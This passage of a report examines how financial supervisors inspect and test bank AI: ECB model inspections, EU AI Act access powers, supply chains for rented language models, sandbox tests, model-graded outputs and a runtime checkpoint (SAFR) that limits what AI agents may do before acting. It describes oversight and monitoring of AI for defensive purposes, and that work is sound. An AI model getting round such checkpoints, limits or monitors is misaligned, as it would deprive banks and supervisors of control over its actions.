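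readable share = scorecard estimate ÷ (scorecard estimate + size of the correction)

They called a prediction machine-learning-driven if this share was below 0.7. In survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, predictions for rural people fell into that category 18 percentage points more often than predictions for urban people. The gap was 32 points between people with no more than primary education and those with more schooling, who fell into it less often. There was almost no gap between men and women.

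The formula itself probably produces part of these gaps. With a correction of 0.05, someone with a scorecard estimate of 0.40 has a readable share of 0.89 and someone with an estimate of 0.10 has 0.67, so the same correction counts as opaque only for the second person. The model predicted who had a bank account, so people from groups with few accounts would tend to get low estimates. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the size of the estimate. The data also contain no loan decisions. The study is better evidence that supervisors should look at explanations by group than of how large the gaps are at real lenders.

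### Inspecting capital models

The European Central Bank (ECB) has much greater access to the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank needs the ECB's permission to use such a model, so it can't keep the model secret from the ECB and still use it for this purpose.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) is a binding rule on how supervisors assess banks' credit risk models. Supervisors must verify that the documentation would let an outsider understand the model and replicate its development. If the bank bought the model, they must also verify that the bank's staff understand it well enough and that they themselves have full access to all relevant information. A bank would have great difficulty meeting these conditions with a rented language model, since it can't repeat the model's training.

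The ECB's non-binding *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) describes how inspectors work. They have the right to read-only access to all relevant computer systems. They interview staff, follow a process from start to finish to see whether it matches the written procedure, and examine samples of individual loans. They also recalculate the bank's figures and may ask its customers or trading partners to confirm them.

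For example, a bank may report that 120 of 10,000 mortgages defaulted in a year. An inspector counts 150 in the payment records, because the bank left out 30 borrowers whose loans it restructured just before they would have counted as defaults. The true rate is 1.5%, not 1.2%, and a model fitted to the bank's figure would lead the bank to set aside too little capital. The inspector can find this error without understanding the model.

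To test the model, inspectors ask the bank to run it under past or hypothetical market conditions. The ECB chooses the test, but the bank carries it out, so inspectors still have to make sure the bank used the right version of the model and reported every result.

Inspectors grade their findings from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high). The bank has two weeks to comment on the draft report. The ECB can then refuse permission to use the model, restrict it to certain loans, raise the capital figure it produces or set a deadline for fixing it. These decisions are binding, and a bank that ignores them may lose its permission. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlining supervisory guidance to improve clarity and transparency*, the ECB plans to revise the guide in depth.

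The guide does not cover consumer protection inspections, which remain the responsibility of national authorities. But under EU rules, banks are expected to use the ratings from their capital models when they approve loans too, so that they don't build the models only to reduce their capital. Inspectors could therefore spend weeks examining a model that affects thousands of applicants without checking whether it disadvantages women.

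### Machine learning in capital models

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to a separate guide on how it interprets the rules for capital models. It kept the section when it updated the guide in June 2026. According to a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), banks should show that a model's complexity is justified and give explanations suited to each audience. Validators should test the model on later data as well as on data held back from training. They should also assess the explanation tools at least once a year.

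Training often involves random choices, such as the order in which the computer processes the data, so an inspector who repeats it with the same data and code can end up with a different model. The ECB expects banks to record these choices, including the seed, which is the number the computer uses to generate them. Without the seed, an inspector can't tell whether a different result is due to chance or to a false statement in the documentation.

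### Approval before inspection

The ECB has since reduced its routine inspections. Before 1 October 2026, a material change to a credit risk model normally led to an on-site investigation. Banks can now introduce such a change shortly after submitting a complete application, as the ECB (2026) announced in March. The bank's own control function must first credibly confirm that the new model meets the rules. In sensitive cases, the ECB can still require an on-site investigation before the bank uses the model.

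A floor limits how much the bank can gain from the new model before the ECB has investigated it. Risk weights are the percentages that determine how much capital each loan requires, and the new model can't reduce them below 98% of their current level. Suppose a bank must hold €300 million against a set of loans, and its new model would cut this to €240 million. Until the investigation is complete, the bank must hold €294 million, so its requirement falls by €6 million instead of €60 million.

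The ECB's figures support the shift. In 2025 it carried out 74 investigations, more than 90% of them because a bank had asked for approval of a new model or a material change. At most seven began for another reason, such as the ECB's own suspicions. The ECB now wants to concentrate on models that behave differently from other banks' models or may perform poorly when the economy changes.

The drawback is that only the bank's own validators check many new models before use. The floor does not protect a borrower whom the new model rates wrongly if the bank also uses that rating to decide on loans.

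### Supervisors' own test methods

France's banking and insurance supervisor, the ACPR, proposed a way to audit algorithms in a 2020 discussion paper, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. The paper distinguishes four levels of explanation, from a plain account of what an algorithm does to enough detail for an auditor to replicate it. An auditor would study the code and documents. She would also test the model on data she had chosen and compare it with a rival model, much as a bank's own validator does.

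In 2021 the ACPR invited teams to try to explain credit models that they could query but not open. This was an exercise rather than an inspection, and the discussion paper is not binding on banks.

Project Noor is a more recent attempt to give supervisors their own tools. The BIS Innovation Hub runs it from Hong Kong with the HKMA, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank. The Hub's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a planned prototype that would let supervisors check a model's explanations, fairness and robustness in a controlled setting while protecting private data. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*, the partners intended to work with AI companies and banks over 12 months.

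The project description, last updated in August 2025, lists the work as ongoing and reports no results. Noor's main advantage would be independence. A bank that calculates its own Shapley values also chooses the reference applicant, but a supervisor with her own software could try several. She would still need the bank to give her a working copy of the model or a way to query it, and the project as described gives her no power to demand either.

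### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does create such powers, though with gaps. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Under Article 74, the authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act for AI directly connected with the institution's financial services, unless the member state chooses another authority. By default, then, a French supervisor, not the ECB, enforces the Act for a French bank's loan model. A company that sells credit scores but isn't a regulated financial institution may answer to a different authority.

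The authority gets full access, remotely where appropriate, to the documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. It can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

Article 74 doesn't clearly give the authority access to the model's weights. This is a serious omission for neural networks, because the source code may be only a short program that runs the network, while nearly everything the network has learned is in the weights. The Act does let certain outside assessors inspect a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, so the omission in Article 74 is less likely to be an oversight. Those assessors don't check credit-scoring systems, whose providers do their own assessments.

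The article doesn't expressly let the authority send its own test cases to a live system either, although the authority could argue that its general powers to test products allow this. The article also places the duty to grant access on the provider. A bank is the provider of a model it builds but usually not of one it buys, so the supervisor may have to request access from a company it has never dealt with.

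The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. AI that calculates banks' capital requirements is not meant to count as high-risk under the Act.

### Staff and skills

Supervisors also need staff who can use the access they have. Central Banking reports that supervisors don't need to know how to build advanced AI but must understand it well enough to challenge a firm. In *Banking application of machine learning techniques in internal ratings-based models*, Banco de España expected machine learning to require staff with different professional backgrounds, as well as more training and research.

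Supervisors with small teams can get help in several ways. The ECB can add outside consultants to an inspection if they sign confidentiality agreements. The states in the insurance pilot met weekly, according to Bressler's *Technological advancements are top of mind at the NAIC* (2026), so a regulator who had seen an unfamiliar claims model could warn the others. Shared software such as Noor might also help, though somebody still has to recognise a misleading result.

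The shortage is likely to be worst where lending has changed fastest. Kenya's central bank began formally supervising digital lenders in 2022, after the market had grown to several billion dollars a year. Many of these lenders' customers have no credit record, so lenders increasingly rely on data such as phone use. Kanziga and colleagues designed their audit partly for supervisors in this position. It requires the model's two components and information about the applicants, but not a team able to build a rival model. A supervisor with even fewer resources could require every lender to submit a standard file of applications and decisions, then count approvals by group using little more than a spreadsheet.

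### The case against wider access

Banks and insurers have reasons to resist. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported opposition to the insurance questionnaire before the pilot began, even though it asks only for answers and documents. Deeper access means handing over customers' financial details and models that cost millions to develop, and a leaked fraud model would show criminals how to avoid it. These are good reasons to have examiners work on the bank's premises with read-only access, but weaker reasons to refuse examiners altogether, because supervisors already hold confidential data and work under secrecy laws.

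A stronger objection to inspecting every model is the work and delay it causes. Under the ECB's earlier procedure, banks sometimes had to run an old and a new model side by side while they waited for a decision. If the new model was better, the delay also kept the worse one in use. Inspecting a model that sorts internal mail would waste both the bank's and the supervisor's time.

The hardest problem is that people may take a supervisor's test as a guarantee. The New York investigation covered one product, Apple Card, in one state for about three months, and the Department warned that its outcome did not disprove wider inequality in access to credit. A bank's staff may also relax once a supervisor has approved a model, or tune the next version to pass the same test. The BIS Innovation Hub tries to prevent such complacency by insisting that banks remain responsible for explaining their models.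 Supervisors could also publish which model version, period, groups and measures they tested, and change some of the test cases each time.

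## General-purpose models bought from outside suppliers

To test a credit model that a bank built itself, an examiner needs to deal only with the bank, which her agency licenses. A rented language model usually reaches the bank through several companies, each of which holds part of the evidence she needs. The bank may have a contract with only one of them, and its supervisor may have no power over any of them.

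### From the developer to the bank

A hypothetical bank in Singapore buys a tool for summarising loan files. When a credit officer uploads a file, the software vendor's program selects the relevant pages, adds an instruction and sends both to a language model. An AI developer in another country trained the model, which runs on a cloud company's computers.

| Company | What it knows | What the bank sees | What the bank can test |
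|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Training data, weights, its own test results | Whatever the developer publishes | Nothing directly |
| Cloud company | Outages, break-ins, who can reach the computers | Security certificates, uptime figures | How often the tool is down |
| Software vendor | Its instruction, the model version, what it sent to the model | Product documents, promises in the contract | Summaries of the bank's own files |

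Suppose a summary leaves out a missed payment. The vendor's program may have skipped the page that recorded it, a fault at the cloud company may have cut the file short, or the model may have received the page but omitted the payment. The bank can't tell which from the summary alone. The quickest way to narrow down the cause is to check the vendor's log of what it sent. If the page is in the log, the vendor's program didn't skip it. The bank can check this without the developer's secrets, but it needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep logs and hand them over.

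The bank answers to the applicant and to its supervisor for the loan, but other companies know most about the model. The vendor answers to the bank mainly for what it promised in the contract. The developer and the cloud company have contracts with the vendor rather than the bank, so the bank usually can't demand anything from them. If the supervisor asks the bank for evidence about the model, she gets at best what the vendor was able to obtain.

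### Why the bank remains responsible

According to CNA, under MAS's final guidelines a bank is accountable for any AI used in the services it delivers, including AI from outside suppliers. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing third-party AI risks among the key expectations.

Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* summarises the November 2025 draft, which gave more detail. Under the draft, controls on third-party AI should match the AI's materiality. The bank should test the AI in its own use and with its own data. If the vendor discloses too little, the bank should make up for it with "compensatory testing". It should also examine its supply chain, plan for a supplier's failure, watch for heavy dependence on a few suppliers and update its contracts.

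ASIFMA replied that banks often can't get the evidence. It said they have limited information about the data behind third-party models, and that suppliers frequently change their products without notice. It asked when MAS would consider a supplier's disclosure "inadequate", and how that test would apply to commercial models, open-source models and finished software. ASIFMA was also unsure whether "development" controls meant checking how the supplier builds its AI or only overseeing the product once the bank has it.

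ASIFMA mainly proposed that each company be responsible for what it controls. A bank that runs a model on its own computers would have more duties than one that builds a tool on a rented model, and a bank that buys a finished tool would have the fewest. Suppliers would provide attestations and certificates for the parts they control.

That is a sensible way for a bank and a supplier to divide the work, but a poor way to divide responsibility towards customers. MAS licenses the bank and generally has no such authority over a foreign developer. If MAS released the bank from responsibility for the developer's part, it might have nobody to hold to account when a bank refuses someone a loan because of a model's summary. Banks would also have a reason to buy the tools they understand least. The weakness in MAS's position is that making a bank accountable doesn't give the bank any evidence about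 the model.

The draft extended to AI that suppliers use in their own work, but most ASIFMA members wanted it to cover only AI that the firm itself buys. The narrower scope would rightly exclude incidental uses, such as a courier company planning its routes with AI, because a bank gains nothing by validating the route planner. It would also exclude a language model that a surveyor uses to draft home valuations for a bank, because the bank is buying the valuation and not the AI, even though an error could change the size of a mortgage. ASIFMA's alternative suggestion, to include AI with a high impact, would cover the surveyor's model but not the courier's. CNA's account suggests that MAS kept a broad scope, though banks can still match their effort to the risk.

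In the draft, the paragraph on third-party AI was part of the life-cycle controls. If MAS kept it there, the later deadline of October 2028 applies.

### What a bank can test for itself

Testing can make up for some of the missing information. The hypothetical bank can't find out whether the developer trained the model on many Malay-language documents, but it can compare the model's summaries of Malay and English files. If the Malay summaries are just as good, the mix of training data matters much less for this use. If they are worse, the bank has reason to restrict the tool to English files, even without knowing the cause.

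Tests can also reveal some changes that the vendor didn't announce. The bank can submit the same 50 files every Monday and measure what percentage of the important facts appear in the summaries. A sudden fall from 95% to 80% would show that something had changed, but not which company had changed it. The test could miss a change that affects only rare cases, such as applicants with two bankruptcies, unless the 50 files include some.

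The bank can't learn what happens to its customers' files afterwards by testing the summaries, which would look the same whether the vendor deleted the files within an hour, kept them for a year or let the developer train on them. The bank needs a contractual promise about the files and someone with the access to check that it is kept. Compensatory testing is therefore a reasonable substitute for information about a model's behaviour, but not about its supplier's.

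If neither documents nor tests give enough assurance, the bank can limit how it uses the tool. It might allow summaries only for loans below $5,000, or require the officer to read the payment history herself. Such limits reduce the time the tool saves, so a credible supplier document can be worth paying for.

### Contract terms and whether banks get them

Banks typically want a contract to give them a right to audit the supplier, notice of new versions, reports of incidents and help when they leave the supplier. The draft guidelines mentioned audit rights and notice when a supplier introduces AI into a service.

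The usefulness of an audit right depends on the access it includes. An auditor who visits a data centre can check the locks and the list of people with passwords, but finding out whether the model treats part-time workers fairly requires running test cases. Security certificates have the same limit. A bank concerned about the model's behaviour should ask for a stable test account, permission to share its results with its supervisor but not publish them, and the supplier's own test results for similar tasks.

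Notice of changes has to pass through the whole chain, which can leave the bank too little time to retest. Suppose the developer gives its direct customers 60 days' notice before it retires a model version. The vendor spends 45 days adapting its software, then tells the bank. The bank needs 28 days to retest the tool but has only 15. It must either use a version it hasn't finished testing or switch the tool off for 13 days. The bank could ask for the right to keep the old version until its tests are complete, but the vendor can't safely promise this unless the developer has promised the vendor the same.

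ASIFMA wanted to require notice only from general-purpose model suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm. That would spare banks many notices about minor features. But it would not cover the case above, because the bank's contract is with the vendor rather than the model's supplier.

A bank can learn from incident reports about errors that its own tests might take years to find. If the tool confuses two customers with the same name once in 50,000 files, a bank that summarises 10,000 files a year may go years without seeing the error. A vendor with 100 such clients would receive about 20 reports of it a year if the clients noticed and reported every case.

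Contracts between banks and AI developers are rarely public, so there is little direct evidence of how often banks obtain these terms. ASIFMA's complaint about unannounced changes suggests that its members often lack effective notice, even though they include large international firms that presumably bargain better than a small lender. But ASIFMA was arguing for lighter duties and gave no figures. Linklaters' *Asia Financial Regulatory Bulletin April 2026* (2026) reports that MAS consulted in March on an update to its framework for third-party risk in general, so MAS may still ask for more.

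European Union law leaves less to negotiation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding regulation on how financial firms manage technology risk, has applied since January 2025. When a technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and to give the bank enough time to move elsewhere when it leaves. A bank can therefore tell a supplier that the law doesn't allow it to sign without these terms. But the terms bind only the company that signs, so a vendor whose product uses another developer's model still has to secure matching rights from that developer.

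### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

An exit plan sets out what the bank will do if it loses a supplier. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis of US model licensing. The episode is a useful test for exit plans because they usually cover bankruptcies and computer failures, not government orders. A promise of 60 days' notice would have helped little, since a supplier has to obey a government order whatever its contracts require.

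The order affected only two models, so a bank could have switched to an older one from the same developer. That works only if the bank still has its instructions and test results for the older model. If an order covered all of a developer's models, the bank would need to use another developer's model or have its own staff do the work.

Both options cost money before anything goes wrong. The invented bank with forty uses spent 160 hours a year retesting its four high-rated ones. Keeping a second developer's model ready for those four would take about another 160 hours a year if that model changed as often. Relying on staff looks cheaper only while the tool is working. If the tool saves 20 minutes on each of 300 files a day, losing it adds 100 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 13 officers full-time. Staff would also have to remember how to summarise a file without the tool.

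Buying from a second vendor may not help, because two vendors with different names, prices and interfaces may rent the same model. One order would then disable both tools. The draft's call for supply chain assessments is valuable because a bank can find out whether its vendors share a model by asking each one which model it uses and where it runs.

A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own computers has the most control. Nobody else can change the model's version or switch it off, although a government could still forbid its use. The bank also has to secure and maintain the model itself, and the model may be weaker than the best rented ones.

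### Supervising cloud companies directly

A bank with a good exit plan may still be unable to carry it out, because hundreds of others will try to move to the same alternative at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored the risk from shared suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few of them could threaten stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created powers for this oversight in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect in January 2025.

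The first designations took another 18 months. On 10 July 2026 the Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, through specific European or UK subsidiaries, as critical third parties. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says the regulators can gather information from the companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Tech Monitor reports that the companies must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. They must also follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles for regulated financial firms.

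These powers are binding, but they don't cover whether a model is fair or accurate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) shares the oversight with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the oversight covers only the resilience of the services that the companies provide to UK financial firms. For example, the regulators could ask Google Cloud how soon a bank's summarising tool would be running again after a fire, but they could not use this regime to find out whether the tool leaves out more missed payments for some applicants than for others.

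The Treasury told Parliament that designation implies no judgement on a service's "quality, security or reliability", as quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). A vendor that advertised its host's designation as proof of safety would therefore be misleading banks, which remain responsible for checking their suppliers.

The UK has not designated any company that specialises in developing AI. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers. Its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the four cloud designations and said a time might come to consider specific AI firms. The Mills Review, an independent review for the FCA, expects much critical financial infrastructure to run on AI by 2030. The Treasury intends to designate only a few companies. It may not need to designate an AI developer to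 cover some outages, because banks often reach models through the four designated clouds. But a developer can withdraw its model while the cloud is still working, as happened in June.

From 18 March 2027, new rules will require UK firms to report operational incidents and their use of third parties. The reports should help regulators identify which suppliers many firms share, though they may not show what the firms' contracts with those suppliers allow.

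The EU has a longer list. In November 2025 its financial authorities designated 19 companies under DORA, and National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and Orange among them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on that first list. The authorities can demand information, inspect the companies and recommend changes. If a company refuses, a national supervisor can as a last resort require banks to suspend their use of the service. These powers are considerable, but like the UK's they concern security, outages and continuity. British and European regulators have agreed to coordinate, mainly to reduce the risk from cyberattacks and outages, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

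### Claude Mythos Preview

A model can also endanger a bank that has never bought it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws.

A bank outside the programme could apply none of the usual controls, because the model was not in its inventory and the bank had no contract with Anthropic to enforce. It also could not use the model to look for security flaws in its own systems, though attackers might soon have something comparable. The bank would still benefit if its suppliers had access, since a cloud company that fixes a flaw fixes it for all its customers.

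Supervisors responded by treating such models as a threat to the whole financial system. Tan reports that in July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce to strengthen banks' collective defences against risks from frontier models. The same month, the Bank of England's committee warned that rapid advances in these models had increased cyber risks to financial stability, and called for the oversight of critical third parties to be put into practice.

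A shared taskforce makes sense because banks run much of the same software, so many often share the same weakness. But supervisors could do little about access to the model, because the developer chose who could use it. When a small bank got access depended on that choice rather than on how much harm the bank's failure would cause.

### The EU's powers over AI developers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public authority the power to test a general-purpose model's behaviour. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the companies that develop these models and offer them in the EU. Article 53 requires developers to document their models for the AI Office and publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also inform companies that build the models into their own AI systems about the models' capabilities and limits.

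That last duty helps the vendor more than the bank, because a bank is entitled to the developer's information only if it builds its own tool on a rented model. If it buys a finished tool, it has to ask the vendor to pass the information on. In either case, the developer may withhold trade secrets.

Developers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55, including testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can demand query access and source code, and can hire independent experts. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

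| Regime | Companies covered | Could it test availability? | Could it test fairness or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Four cloud and technology companies | Yes | No |
| DORA | 19 technology companies | Yes | No |
| AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models | Only as part of a wider risk | Behaviour, yes; fairness, only if the harm is widespread |

The definition of systemic risk limits how far fairness is covered, because it includes harm to fundamental rights only on a large scale. If a model describes applicants with foreign names less favourably in almost any setting, the AI Office might have grounds to investigate, since thousands of companies may use the model. But a vendor could instruct an even-handed model to "flag unstable work histories", and the resulting tool could mark down women who took time off to have children. The model's developer would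 have done nothing wrong, and testing the model without that instruction would not reveal the problem.

If the vendor's tool counts as high-risk, the authority that enforces the AI Act's rules on credit scoring would oversee it, with access under Article 74 through the tool's provider. One authority may therefore hold the evidence about the model while another investigates the loan decisions. An April bulletin from HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the ECB has stressed the importance of letting banking supervisors share information with the authorities that enforce the Act. Without that sharing, a supervisor could spend months searching a bank's files for a fault that the AI Office had already found in the model.

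## Testing general-purpose models in the task they perform

A loan summary can go wrong because of the software around the language model or the officers who use it, so certifying the model alone would cover only part of the risk. Banks and some supervisors have therefore begun to test whole applications. An application includes the task, the instruction sent to the model (the prompt), the documents the software retrieves, the filters that screen the output and the person who reviews it.

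### Why a good model isn't enough

In an invented example, a bank's loan files are so long that its summarising tool first searches for the relevant pages. In files that contain a missed payment, the search finds the right page 97% of the time. When the model receives that page, it mentions the payment 98% of the time. The summary therefore mentions the payment in 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%, of these files and omits it from the other 5%. If credit officers notice 40% of the omissions, the bank decides about 3% of these applications without anyone knowing about the missed payment.

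If the bank tested only the model, giving it the right page each time, the bank would measure an omission rate of 2%. It might also choose to improve the model when improving the search would help more. A model that mentions the payment 99.5% of the time would reduce omissions from 4.9% to 3.5%, while a search that finds the right page 99.5% of the time would reduce them to 2.5%.

The officers need testing too, with planted omissions. The test should be run during an ordinary working day, because an officer who has an hour for each file will catch more omissions than an officer who has ten minutes.

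### From test files to an acceptance limit

Ten banks helped write the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), a voluntary guide published in March 2026. One of its two worked cases is summarising documents. The banks consider summaries of everyday documents low-risk, and summaries used in decisions such as loan underwriting high-risk. They recommend comparing outputs with an agreed "ground truth" and testing whether a user's wording can sway the summary. For example, an officer who writes "this looks like a strong application" should get the same facts as one who doesn't.

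The handbook lets each bank choose the numbers. The invented bank could start with 400 past files. Two officers separately list the facts that a summary of each file must mention, and a third settles their disagreements. A random sample may contain only one or two applicants with a past bankruptcy, so the bank adds more such files and reports their results separately. The developers must not see the test files while they adjust the prompt, or the prompt may work mainly on those files.

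Next, the bank needs an acceptance limit. Suppose its officers leave out something important in 2% of the summaries they write by hand, and the bank wants the tool to do at least as well. If the tool fails on 8 of the 400 files, its measured failure rate is 2%, but its true rate could easily be higher. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the bank can accept no more than 3 failures.

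A tool with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, would fail this test more than half the time. The same tool would almost always pass with 2,000 files, but checking them at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours instead of 100. As with fairness measures, the bank should choose the limit and the number of files before it sees any results.

After launch, an officer checks 50 random summaries a week, and three or more serious omissions trigger an investigation. If 1% of all summaries have serious omissions, a false alarm occurs about once in 70 weeks. If the rate rises to 4%, each week's check has roughly a one-in-three chance of triggering an investigation, so detection takes about three weeks on average. By then, a bank that summarises 300 files a day would have produced nearly 200 faulty summaries. Rerunning a fixed set of files after every update would reveal many faults sooner.

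The bank also needs to know what to do when monitoring raises an alert. The Association of Banks in Singapore suggests contingency plans such as returning to manual work, switching to a backup model, or going back to an older version.

### Hong Kong's sandbox

The HKMA has published some of the most detailed accounts of such tests. It works with Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology hub, to run a sandbox, a controlled setting in which banks try out generative AI with feedback from the supervisor. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) covers the first group, in which 10 banks and four technology partners tried 15 uses. The HKMA sent the report to every bank as practical guidance, with a covering letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025).

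One bank had a language model draft reports of suspected money laundering. The bank scored the drafts with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a text's wording matches a human-written version on a scale from 0 to 1. With an improved prompt, the drafts scored below 0.02. After the bank trained the model further on 1,000 examples, they scored above 0.86.

This is strong evidence that the model learned to write in the bank's style, but weaker evidence that the reports were accurate. "The customer missed no payments" and "The customer missed two payments" share four of their five words, so a simple version of ROUGE gives the pair 0.80. A bank that summarises loan files should count missing and false facts instead.

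Another bank tested a chatbot for bias with pairs of questions that differed in only one attribute, such as the customer's age. It replaced any mention of the attribute in the answers with a placeholder, then compared the answers' wording, clarity and tone. It assessed more than 500 results, but the HKMA's report doesn't give the number of pairs whose answers differed.

The report also describes filters that rewrite customers' questions to prevent biased answers. In its example, a filter changes "an elderly retiree" to "an individual with a low-risk tolerance and fixed income". This removes the word "elderly" but keeps the stereotype, since a wealthy retiree may be happy to take risks.

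The sandbox also included credit decisions. One bank trained a model to assess small businesses' eligibility for loans and set out its reasoning in steps for loan officers to check. The participating banks reported that users rated more than 70% of AI-written credit assessments as valuable references. A supervisor can't tell from these ratings whether the businesses repaid or whether the model treated them fairly.

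### When a model marks another model's work

Some banks in the sandbox had one language model grade another's output, which is much cheaper than having staff read everything. But grading models also make mistakes, and those mistakes matter most when the errors they are meant to detect are rare.

Suppose a bank has 5,000 summaries, of which 100 contain a serious omission. The grader catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 3% of the 4,900 good summaries, or 147. It flags 237 summaries, so the bank would estimate an error rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%. If staff read the flagged summaries, they will find that only 38% are faulty. They also need to read a sample of the unflagged summaries to estimate how many omissions the grader missed.

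Under the HKMA's sample prompt, a grader rates the fairness of a single answer from 1 to 5, but one answer rarely reveals unequal treatment. For example, a polite suggestion to apply for a smaller loan looks fine until someone sees that another customer with the same finances did not get one.

Graders will become more important in the sandbox's second group, where banks plan to use AI to manage the risks of other AI. According to the HKMA, this group covers 27 uses from 20 banks and 14 technology partners.

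### Singapore's toolkit and the UK's live tests

Singapore has put more effort into guidance than into shared trials. In March 2026, MAS published a voluntary toolkit from Project MindForge. It consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page handbook for practitioners and 23 pages of case studies (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*). Linklaters lists 17 considerations from the executive handbook, including testing each use before launch, planning how to monitor it and recording later changes.

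The case studies come from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. DBS describes CodeBuddy, an assistant that helps its programmers write code, and the safeguards around it, such as human oversight, strict data controls and a phased launch. A coding assistant is easier to test than a loan summariser because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. The safeguards would also suit a loan summariser, but another bank can't tell from a list of safeguards how many errors got past them.

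The UK's FCA helps firms test AI on real customers. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026) lists seven firms in the first group, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the lender Gain Credit. The second group of eight includes Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and the credit bureau Experian (Retail Banker International, 2026). They are testing uses such as investment guidance, explanations of credit scores and payments made by agents. Advai, an AI testing specialist, provides technical evidence (FCA).

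Live tests can reveal problems that tests on old files can't, such as customers misunderstanding an explanation of their credit score. But errors can harm real people, so firms have to start small, and a small trial will probably miss rare errors. The firms also volunteered, which makes them a poor guide to the rest of the industry. The second group's tests were due to finish by the end of 2026, and an evaluation is due in early 2027 (FCA, 2026). Until then, there is little public evidence of what the tests found. QA Financial reports that MAS and the FCA agreed in late 2025 to work together on testing AI.

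### Checking an agent before it acts

A credit officer can correct a faulty summary before it affects anyone, but an agent that approves loans may send the money before anyone checks its decision. In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the resulting action. The group included HSBC, JPMorganChase, OCBC, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

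Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes four components of safeguards for AI agents. Suppose an agent tries to approve an $8,000 loan. The first component confirms that the agent is on the bank's register. The second holds the bank's rules, one of which lets this agent approve loans of up to $5,000 by itself. The third compares the loan with the rules and sends it to an employee. In other cases, it could allow the action, allow it but flag it for monitoring, or block it. The fourth records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

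The checkpoint enforces limits but doesn't test the agent's judgement. If the agent mistakes annual pay for monthly pay and approves a $4,000 loan, the loan still goes through because the amount is within the agent's limit. The bank still has to test the agent on past applications, as it would a summarising tool.

A bank can install SAFR either by having the agent produce a record before each action or by having a gateway intercept the agent's requests to other systems, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway seems safer for high-risk actions because it doesn't rely on the agent to produce the record. With either method, examiners could use the log to count approvals and escalations by group if the bank can match the entries to its customers.

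The paper includes examples from companies such as OCBC, Manulife and Mastercard. The further pilots and sandbox trials that MAS is backing could produce more evidence on how often the checkpoint stops a harmful action and how often it delays a harmless one.

### Matched pairs

Banks can use matched pairs to test both agents and summarising tools for unequal treatment. A tester copies an application, changes only a name or another sign of the applicant's group, and runs both versions. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from that change.

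When copying a loan file, the tester has to change the applicant's name everywhere it appears, which may include payslips, bank statements and a letter from an employer. If the tester changes the name on the application form but misses a payslip, the model may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud, and the test will measure its response to that mismatch.

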